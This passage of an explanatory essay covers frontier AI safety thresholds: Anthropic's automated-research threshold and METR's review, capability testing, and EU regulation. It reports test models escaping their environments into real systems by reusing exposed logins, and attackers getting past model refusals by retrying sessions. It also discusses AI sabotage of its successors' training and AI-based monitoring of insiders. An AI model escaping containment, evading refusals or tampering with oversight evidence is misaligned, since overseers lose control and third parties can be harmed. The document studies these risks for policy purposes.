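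In the policy's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, or 81-fold (9 × 9) over two years. Doubling the pace would fit those two years of growth into one, so effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year, not 18-fold. It would double about every 1.9 months instead of every 3.8.

Anthropic notes in the policy that this "is not the same idea" as doubling researchers' productivity. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that if AI speeds up only algorithmic improvement, and not the growth in training compute, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total pace. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times as fast, then widens the range to between 2 and 3 because both the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

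Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and also experiments, which need chips. Cotra uses a simple model in which the two matter equally:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √labour × √experiment compute

Making progress two to three times as fast with the same chips takes four to nine times the labour. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the faster pace takes even more labour. Cotra's rough final estimate is ten times the labour.

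The answer depends heavily on how much of the growth comes from algorithms. If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year in the ninefold example, algorithms would have to go from improving 2.25-fold a year to about 20-fold. Algorithmic gains would then double 3.7 times as often, which by Cotra's formula would take about 14 times the labour. Under the same assumptions, doubling researchers' productivity would speed up overall progress by only about 15 percent. A company could therefore see very large gains in researchers' productivity and still be far from the threshold.

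### The evidence from February to August

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR, which had access to some non-public material, examined the argument in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and did not think the evidence supported the conclusion.

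Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers from such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. More importantly for the threshold, its argument didn't account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

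METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. It recommended that Anthropic report more *leading indicators*, measures that change before a speed-up shows in finished models.

Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14, covering February to July. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that the company's best task-based tests had by then become too easy to be informative. Benzinga reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low and wrote that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2".

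The private version of the report was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Both versions can be accurate, but the public one omitted this statement, which mattered most to anyone watching the threshold.

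### METR's two November publications

METR had read the private version, and on November 5 it published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated from figures in the private report that research had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, and thought the public version understated the change. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by July.

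On the same day, METR published a wider study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August 12 to October 29, members of a small METR team worked inside Anthropic for roughly the hours of 2.5 full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

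METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. The pace of improvement on this index since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

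The policy's ninefold example shows how much these differences would matter over a year:

| Estimate | Acceleration | Yearly growth from a ninefold baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Low figure that would not surprise METR | 1.3 | 17-fold |
| METR's estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4 | 22-fold |
| METR's main estimate from the index | 1.9 | 65-fold |
| METR's calculation from the private August report | 1.97 | 76-fold |
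| Anthropic's threshold | 2 | 81-fold |
| High figure that would not surprise METR | 3 | 729-fold |

The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. "Less than a factor of 2" and "about 2" described nearly the same measurement, but for a rule with a threshold of exactly 2, the choice of wording could decide whether the rule was triggered.

METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought other causes had influenced the initial speed-up in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers described "signs of life".

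Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR reported that the company had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could accelerate other developers. That is a fair concern, since publishing a method for faster research could worsen the race that the threshold is meant to guard against. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

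Bot Mutiny reports two other weaknesses, both of which METR disclosed. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

### Three filings in fifteen days

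Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it also had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner compares three versions of the same passage in its securities filings.

On October 26 the company warned that it might notice a significant acceleration in its development only afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

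On November 10, Anthropic removed the sentence about current models. It had now determined that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. It kept the admission that it had missed an acceleration before.

The system card for Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was dated a day earlier. In this published report on the model's abilities and risks, the company wrote that it did not consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model did not seem close to replacing the research staff. The card and the filing are compatible because the card is about one model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading. But someone who read only the card would have concluded that nothing had crossed the threshold.

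Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The filing does not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models but could not describe them because of the redactions.

### Why a rate is hard to locate

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version, concluded on November 6 that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR had found that progress roughly doubled over the past year and judged AI to be the main reason it was continuing, and Cotra thought these findings met the policy's definition. Others doubted that the evidence supported this conclusion, and their objections show why it is hard to tell when a speed threshold has been crossed.

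Acceleration is measured against a baseline. In late 2026 a pseudonymous writer pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reasoning training. Nobody credited AI research assistants for that speedup, because they were not good enough. Anthropic's models did not show a similar speedup until late 2025, so Anthropic may have received the same boost from reasoning training later.

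If that is right, a doubling was possible without help from AI, and Anthropic's slow earlier years make its recent progress look more unusual than it is. METR's lower estimate of 1.4, which includes all developers, is consistent with this, but METR also suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have understated its models' abilities, or that its models might be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. nostalgebraist's argument explains a one-time increase in pace better than further acceleration, which would be harder to attribute to a single new method.

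The choice of historical period can change the result just as much. The 2025 policy used a baseline of about 35-fold growth a year, against which 81-fold growth would be an acceleration of only about 1.24 times, well short of a doubling. The ninefold figure is illustrative, not measured, but a company could move much closer to or further from this threshold by changing what it counts as normal.

Anthropic has also been buying far more computing power. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But researchers also use compute for experiments, and *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that Anthropic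 would have had strong reason to buy more compute as AI made its researchers more productive. Counting that additional compute lowers AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80 percent to less than half.

Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs rise fourfold, progress becomes four times as fast, with labour contributing a factor of about 2.1 and compute about 1.9. But Tadepalli also says the company buys the extra compute partly because AI has made its researchers more productive. Whether to credit that part to AI is more a matter of accounting than of fact. The policy avoids some of this difficulty because it requires only that automation plausibly account for a "substantial part" of the doubling, so a share somewhat below half might still qualify.

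A single unusually good model can be mistaken for a faster trend. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was a large jump in spring 2026, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the jump may prove temporary if the company used more compute than usual to train the model. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that the data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. On that reading, Anthropic has accelerated considerably but not doubled its pace.

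Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was just a single jump, but that results from models Anthropic had not released make this hard to maintain. Those results also helped raise the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, in one of Anthropic's system cards, to METR's 1.9. The public record here is late and incomplete because outsiders have not seen the most informative models.

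Anthropic warned investors that much of its evidence comes from *lagging indicators*, measures that change only after the thing they measure has happened. Suppose the pace of research doubles one day and an analyst tracks the average pace over the past year. After six months, the average is only 1.5 times the old pace, because it still includes six months from before the change. It reaches double after twelve months, when the company has already made two years of progress at the old pace. If research keeps accelerating, the average stays below the current pace.

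Leading indicators come sooner but are less reliable. Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they once had, but in *When AI builds itself* the company said this almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that AI was making Anthropic's staff even four times as productive. By November, according to Cotra, staff were informally reporting a gain of about 12-fold. That is close to the tenfold gain in Cotra's estimate, but it is the kind of self-report that METR had found so weak in February.

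Tests of research ability may not fill the gap for long. Two weeks after the METR assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities were also becoming harder to measure. A developer that acts early has to rely on forecasts and impressions, but waiting for good evidence will probably mean acting late.

A company can test a model against a biological weapons threshold and withhold it, but a doubled pace of progress is a change in an organisation over a period of time. Several models may contribute to it, along with people and chips, and the crossing may not coincide with any particular release. Testing each model before release, as developers do for other thresholds, could miss the change completely.

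The objections make a doubling by July less certain than Cotra's reading suggests, but there is still a strong case that Anthropic's research has sped up a good deal. On the public evidence, the true factor could easily be above or below 2. Given that uncertainty, Anthropic's decision to count expectations was sensible, because a trigger that required proof would probably have fired long after the change. But the decision also made the determination almost impossible for outsiders to check, because the forecast is secret.

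### What the determination set off

Anthropic wrote in the November 10 filing that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, and that it would publish further reports. The determination did not commit the company to pausing research or withdrawing a model. The 2025 policy would have required a model at the higher level to have at least ASL-4 security, meant to protect its weights from theft by states. The current policy replaces that requirement with plans and goals for the company.

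The most distinctive plan is for an "eyes on everything" state, in which Anthropic would record critical activity in AI development and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. The plan responds directly to a danger the company described to investors, that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude does more of the work. It also relies on AI to help watch AI at a time when people may be less able to check the results themselves.

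Anthropic also plans to do ambitious security research and to test systematically whether its models have dangerous aims, partly by examining their internal workings. It wants its internal testers to find more ways past its safeguards than all the participants in its bounty programmes combined. Zinner notes that more demanding measures are still only recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic has proposed that developers regularly publish *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, covering how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their compute. It plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations verify such figures. Their access would partly make up for the compute check Anthropic dropped during METR's study. A series of comparable figures would also make the next change of pace easier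 to see.

It is less clear whether the determination triggered the policy's requirement for outside review, which depends partly on whether a risk report covers a model past this threshold. If that wording applies only to individual models, Anthropic could meet the threshold through its overall pace while every model it assesses stays below it, and the review might never be required. Anthropic could remove the doubt by treating the November determination as enough to require outside review of its next risk report.

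## Uneven capabilities, and crossings before and after release

Thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks can also be hard to apply, though they look easier than a threshold for the pace of research because they concern a single model. A model can be very good at most parts of a dangerous project and poor at the rest, and the danger can grow without any change to the model.

### One weak step out of five

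Suppose a harmful project has five steps, and all of them must succeed. A model succeeds 95 percent of the time on four of the steps and 20 percent of the time on the fifth. Its average score is 80 percent, but its chance of finishing the project is much lower:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.2 ≈ 0.16

If the next model manages the weak step 90 percent of the time and is otherwise no better, the average rises only to 94 percent, while the chance of finishing jumps to 73 percent. A few other combinations show how little the average reveals:

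| Success on each of four steps | Success on the fifth step | Average | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 33% |
| 100% | 20% | 84% | 20% |
| 95% | 40% | 84% | 33% |
| 95% | 90% | 94% | 73% |

A developer that saw the average score rise from 80 to 84 percent might think the danger was still distant. The next model might then improve on the step that had been holding attackers back. So a danger can arrive abruptly even when most test scores improve smoothly.

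The arithmetic assumes that the attacker gets one try at each step. If the attacker can see that the weak step has failed and try again, ten independent tries raise that step's success rate from 20 percent to 89 percent, and the chance of finishing rises to 73 percent. Ten tries with the old model are about as good as one try with the new one. Retrying is realistic for many cyberattacks but much less so for laboratory work, where a single attempt may take weeks. It also helps less if the attempts all fail for the same reason, such as because the model lacks a necessary fact.

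An attacker can also use a skilled person, a specialised program or another company's model for the weak step. If that substitute succeeds 90 percent of the time, the project again has a 73 percent chance of success, even though the original model's test results have not changed. A finding that a model fails at one essential step is therefore reassuring only about attackers who have no other way to complete it.

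### Testing the whole task

The natural fix is to test the whole project rather than separate skills. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, does this for cyberattacks with practice networks called ranges. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models have solved the institute's hardest range, in which nobody had planted a flaw. Such a result is much harder to dismiss than high scores on tests of separate skills.

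Whole-task tests need many runs, though. A model with a 16 percent chance of finishing the task would fail ten runs in a row about one time in six. A tester would need 17 runs to have about a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success. That may be affordable when the test is a simulated network, but it is very expensive when each run needs human participants and a laboratory.

A whole-task result also doesn't show how close a model is to being dangerous. A model that succeeds about 69 percent of the time on each of the five steps has the same 16 percent chance of finishing the task as the uneven model. If each model has a helper who can do one step 90 percent of the time, the even model's chance rises to only 21 percent, while the uneven model's rises to 73 percent.

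Developers therefore need both kinds of test. Quick tests of each step can show where a model is weak, and a smaller number of full runs can include a person who helps with that step. The tester still has to guess what help a real attacker would have. A developer that assumes very capable helpers will find almost any model dangerous, because sufficiently capable helpers could do the task without it. Measuring the model's uplift therefore also requires a control group of similar helpers who work without the model.

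### Hazards that depend on use

Some dangers depend on where people use a model as well as on what it can do. Anthropic's current policy lists its thresholds under the heading "Capability or usage threshold". The sabotage threshold depends partly on how heavily people rely on a system and what it has access to, and it requires only a "moderate" ability to act independently and to deceive.

Anthropic expects this threshold to matter first inside major AI companies. A system used throughout such a company might be able to influence how its successors are trained, or tamper with the evidence people use to judge whether they are safe. The same concern could later apply to AI systems in government.

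To notice this crossing, a company could track which systems a model can change without approval, how much of its code no person reviews, and how many copies run at once. Anthropic's policy sets no figures for these. It does include one fairly concrete test, based on how a model is used, for deciding what the company's risk reports must cover. The test is whether the company is deploying an internal model for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

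A usage threshold has one advantage over a capability threshold, because a company decides how much access to grant. It can take as long as it likes to prepare safeguards before granting access, and it can withdraw the access later. But reliance usually builds up through many small decisions by different teams. Each new permission may look harmless, and by the time anyone considers them together, withdrawing them could disrupt most of the company's work.

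Anthropic thinks a developer could at first base its safety argument mostly on what its models cannot do. As that becomes harder to show, the developer would need to limit the models' access, review their code, monitor their behaviour and gather evidence that they have no tendency to deceive or sabotage.

### What changes after release

A developer's tests measure what a model can do with the tools and prompts available at the time. People later find better tools and prompts, train the model further, or set several copies to work together. The price of running the model usually falls too. At a tenth of the price, ten attempts at a step the model is weak at cost the same as one did before.

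Good measurements of these gains are scarce. Newman and colleagues cite a study in which a team of AI agents did 4.3 times as well as single agents on a test of exploiting software flaws. If the test measured a success rate, the single agents succeeded at most 23 percent of the time, since a higher rate could not have risen 4.3-fold. A developer that tested only single agents could have seen that low rate and concluded that the danger was modest. The 4.3-fold figure comes from one test and could not hold for models that already succeed often, but it is broadly in line with the older estimate that improvements after training can be equivalent to a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

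Anthropic's earlier six-month rule for full tests was meant to catch such gains. Under the current policy, regular risk reports cover every publicly deployed model, so older models come up for review again. The company also promises an analysis between reports if it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or if it finds that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. In the second case, the analysis must follow within 30 days.

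Neither case covers an outsider publishing a much better tool for a model that is already on sale. Reports can be six months apart, and each may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. A tool that appeared just after one report's cutoff date might therefore go about seven months without being examined in a public report. Anthropic looks for new jailbreaks and misuse between reports, which should catch some problems sooner, but only after someone has begun to exploit them or reported them.

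Late discovery is less serious when the developer runs the model on its own computers, because it can tighten the filters or withdraw the model. A developer that releases *open weights*, which anyone can download, cannot recall the copies and can apply what it learns later only to its next release. Users can also remove the safeguards by training the model further.

The buffer for open weights therefore has to cover every improvement that people will make while the model is useful. At the upper estimate of 20-fold, with effective compute doubling every four months, the developer would have to stop releasing weights about 17 months before its models reached the dangerous level. It could shorten that period by testing with the best available tools and by training the model to be as dangerous as possible before deciding whether to release the weights, but it could not test with tools that do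 not exist yet.

A model can also become less dangerous over time as society's defences improve. For example, a model that is good at exploiting old software flaws poses less danger as organisations fix them. How far a developer can rely on this depends on the hazard and on how quickly people act, and organisations have often been slow to fix software flaws.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that the attackers were using software that lets an AI model search for weaknesses and exploit them with little human direction. The software was originally built for red teaming, in which security staff attack a system, with permission, to find its flaws. Attackers combined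 it with cheap open models or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers.

The AI agents exploited no new kinds of weakness. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC also thought the agents' tools gave them no capability beyond a typical attacker's reach. The agents were faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run on many targets at once. The agency said good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

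Johnson describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker chose the target and asked the model to find a way in, without explaining how. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a common kind of database flaw. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike said that many attackers were content with older models, whose safeguards are easy to overcome. If a model refuses, they can open a new session and try again.

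The formula for expected harm shows how damage can grow in this way. In the earlier illustration, criminals made 1,000 attempts a year, succeeded 5 percent of the time, and caused $100 million in expected harm. Suppose cheap agents raise the number of attempts to 10,000 but are less careful than people and succeed only 3 percent of the time. If each success does as much damage as before, expected harm rises to $600 million a year, even though a test comparing the agents with human criminals would find the agents less capable.

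Capability thresholds at the leading companies were poorly suited to catching this. They apply to each company's own models, and mostly to the newest ones, whereas the attackers could use an older open model from one developer and a free framework from another. The NCSC named six such frameworks and expected the selection to change over time. Companies have more control over resold access, because they can look for accounts that resellers are using and close them. But this depends on how well a company polices its customers, which it could do badly even if it knew exactly what its model could do.

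The increase in attacks also took time to detect. In late September, experts had not yet seen attacks increase to match the record rate at which software makers were issuing fixes (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). They had still not seen such an increase on November 3, when the head of the NCSC warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency dated the increase to September. A trigger based on observed harm might therefore have fired about two months late, even with a national agency monitoring attacks.

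A "marked rise" is imprecise, and it is unclear how many of the attacks would have happened without AI. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, reports that some firms could not keep up with the incidents and blamed AI, while others disagreed. But the NCSC's account of what the attackers did is specific enough to support the main point that cheap, widely available tools can increase harm without any new ability.

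New abilities matter too. On December 1 the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), after the two models solved the AI Security Institute's hardest range. Nothing suggests that the autumn attackers had models this capable. But cheap models may catch up within months or years, so a threshold crossed at the leading companies can at least give everyone else a warning. The warning's value depends on organisations fixing their systems in the meantime, and the autumn attacks succeeded largely because many had not done so.

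### Danger before release

Many safety rules take effect at release, but a model can do harm while its developer is still testing it. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the test environments. Martin reports that in most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. A threshold for expert hacking skill might not have predicted this, because the models did not need it. They were working on a task that called for hacking, in an environment that did not fully contain them.

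This creates a problem for capability triggers. A developer tests a model to learn how strong its safeguards need to be, but has to choose safeguards for the test itself before it has the result. The sensible course is to contain each new model as though it had already crossed the next threshold. Developers would often spend more on containment than a model turned out to need, but the extra containment costs much less than delaying a release.

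The incidents are the first real test of how far the EU's AI Act applies to development. The Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were not enough. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), the Commission's first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation, the monitoring of models in use, and whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

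*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies, and it has not found that either company broke the law.

The dispute is about an exemption for research, testing and development before a product goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) also quotes his view that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one its developer had put into service. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so once a model escapes and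 affects the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example, and that incident did affect customers in the EU. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

Scannell's reading fits well with the Act's definition of putting a system into service, which is its first use for its intended purpose. An escape is close to the opposite of that. The Commission has stronger arguments on other points. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent inside another organisation's live systems is in the real world in the ordinary sense, although nobody planned a test there. The Act also applies to development in at least one respect, since a developer may have to notify the Commission about a large model before training begins. Stanciuc also reports, citing people familiar with the inquiry, that the incidents could count as a failure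 to assess risk during internal research.

The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, considers the existing rules adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission lists loss of control and cyber offence among the systemic risks the rules cover. But rules that cover the right risks can still apply too late. Tech Policy Press noted that although the duties had applied since 2025, the Commission did not gain the power to investigate and fine until days after the first incident became public.

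If the lawyers are right, a company could use its most capable model internally for months before most of the Act's duties applied, and could postpone those duties by delaying release. The Commission's position would make a company answerable, but according to the official, enforcement begins only after the escape has affected somebody. That leaves no lead time, though the prospect of a large fine could persuade companies to improve containment beforehand.

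An earlier trigger could be the first internal use of a new model, or the start of any test that gives it the means to attack other systems. A good argument against going much further is that triggers depend on companies looking hard for dangerous abilities, and some companies would probably test less if testing itself brought heavy legal duties. A rule limited to containment would reduce that risk, because a developer would have to take the same precautions whatever the test found.

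## What happens when the response is costly

A developer that expects a dangerous result to trigger costly obligations has a reason to test less and to interpret the results it does get favourably. Under most if-then commitments, the developer tests its own model, decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and then pays for the response. The more the response costs, the more the developer gains from concluding that the model is still below the threshold, that existing safeguards are good enough, or that the threshold was in the wrong place.

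### How cost shifts the line

The earlier formula for acting under uncertainty gives a sense of how large this effect could be. In the earlier illustration, safeguards were worth introducing above a 1 percent chance of danger, and a pause above about 9 percent. Those figures count harm to everyone. Suppose the company would bear only a tenth of the harm from a miss, because most of the victims would be strangers:

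| Response | Line if the company counts all the harm | Line if it counts a tenth of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | 1% | 9% |
| Pause | 9% | 50% |

When the evidence is as mixed as it was for biological weapons, honest people can disagree about whether the probability is nearer 9 percent or 50. The company will then tend to settle on the answer that lets it do less, even if nobody there lies.

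The formula could also give a 50 percent line for a company that cares about everyone, if its own pause would prevent only a tenth of the harm because its rivals would carry on. Outsiders who saw only what the two companies did could not tell which one was selfish.

Karnofsky has described this pressure from inside Anthropic. Under the 2025 policy, declaring that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to pause or slow down unilaterally. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track, though he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions. His account is fairly good evidence that the pressure was real because it was awkward to admit, even though it also supported the change he was arguing for.

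### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic dealt with the pressure mainly by making the response less demanding. Its earlier policies implied that it would pause training or release if it could not keep risks acceptable, but the February 2026 version removed that language. Williams and Freund point out that it is now unclear whether the company would pause even if it failed to meet its remaining unilateral commitments.

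Anthropic also separated the plans it expects to carry out regardless of what its rivals do from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations now include security meant to stop states from stealing a model's weights, roughly Security Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic itself commits to maintaining the ASL-3 protections it already has.

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. This argument holds only if rivals would continue, they would be less careful, and Anthropic's presence among the leaders makes the world safer. The last claim is the hardest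 to check, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing it.

Another reason was the perverse incentive itself. Karnofsky expected Anthropic to find it easier to be honest about risk once an unwelcome conclusion no longer had such drastic consequences. In November 2026 the company declared that it had met its automated research threshold, which fits his prediction. But this is a single case, and the company had also changed the threshold's definition and was under pressure to disclose its risks to investors.

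Karnofsky also thought that Anthropic could not meet the old requirements alone. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. He cited RAND's judgement that its highest level, Security Level 5, is not currently possible. However, the recommendations mostly call for Level 4, and by his own account the difficulty was meeting the requirements while keeping up with rivals. The old policy already called for a pause in that situation, so this reason adds little unless the collective action argument is right that a pause would do no good.

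### A promise or a first draft

Many critics objected less to the new policy than to the company abandoning the old one. Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had earlier told a sceptic that the conditions for pausing "are very clear". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* lists the abandoned commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Others say that people chose jobs partly because they relied on the promise to pause.

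Hubinger has since replied that the text stated the conditions clearly, and that whether the company might later change the text is a separate question. That is true, but it concedes much of the critics' point, because in practice a pause also depended on whether Anthropic's leaders still thought it was a good idea when the time came.

Karnofsky says he always regarded the first policy as a draft, and that a voluntary pause by individual companies was never one of his main goals for such policies. He now thinks binding commitments are harder to get right than he once believed. A bad one can commit staff to expensive work of little benefit, encourage people to satisfy the wording and ignore the purpose, and turn colleagues against safety work in general. He wants some friction when a company revises its policy, but wants people to judge each change on its merits. He accepts that Anthropic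 was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

It is difficult for outsiders to judge a change on its merits when the company holds most of the evidence and can redact what it publishes. A presumption against loosening safeguards is a crude substitute, but outsiders can apply it. A promise is also most useful when the person who made it later wants to do something else. If the company can drop the promise whenever its view changes, the promise gives little protection against the pressure Karnofsky described.

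Williams and Freund were fairly negative at first but became more positive. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused when necessary, kept it and used an exception to avoid pausing, or dropped it openly and explained why. They prefer the last option, partly because they already doubted that the company would ever pause. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

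They also think that Anthropic could have made firmer promises without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability level. This is a good answer to Karnofsky, because he objects to commitments that may turn out to be harmful, and requiring a board vote seems unlikely to do much harm.

### Clauses about competitors

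The old promise to pause had always come with an exception for what competitors did. Williams and Freund describe the two earlier versions of Anthropic's clause, which appear below with OpenAI's clause and the two main replacements:

| Policy | When the clause applies | What the company may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe | It may loosen its restrictions |
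| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | It may lower its own safeguards, while pressing the US government to act |
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards | It may relax its safeguards if overall risk does not meaningfully rise, but must say so and stay safer than the rival |
| Anthropic, 2026: careful rivals | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained | It must match or exceed their risk reduction, and delay until it can |
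| Anthropic, 2026: clear lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | It must have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while its lead lasts |

A clause like this adds a second condition to the trigger, and the developer judges both. For the second, it has to assess rivals' safeguards and unreleased models, about which it may know very little. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies.

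Under the 2024 wording, a company that knew nothing about its rivals had to keep its safeguards because it had no grounds for using the exception, but under the 2026 wording it has no duty to delay because it lacks the evidence that would create one. A single careless rival also removes the duty that depends on rivals being careful. If Anthropic had five relevant competitors and each independently had an 80 percent chance of being careful enough, the chance that all five were careful enough would be only about a third.

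When METR proposed such exceptions in 2023, it wanted developers to face consequences for using them. A developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe, which would have warned them of the danger. Karnofsky now doubts that anyone would respond while the evidence was still ambiguous, and he fears that rivals would learn that they could drop inconvenient commitments. He may be right that no one would respond, but a public admission would at least have given legislators something definite to act on.

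### Conditional or direct regulation

Some critics think the AI safety field made a strategic mistake in 2023. They say it put most of its talent and money (60 percent, by one critic's rough guess) into tests for dangerous capabilities, the "if", and company policies for responding to them, the "then". In their view, this left too little effort for persuading legislators to regulate directly, through measures such as liability for harm, licensing, or limits on building data centres. These measures would take effect without anyone first finding a dangerous capability.

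The same critic now considers if-then commitments dead and says no company or country signed on to them. That goes too far, since sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards when Astra reached the Critical level. Others in the field think the 60 percent estimate exaggerates how much effort went into this work.

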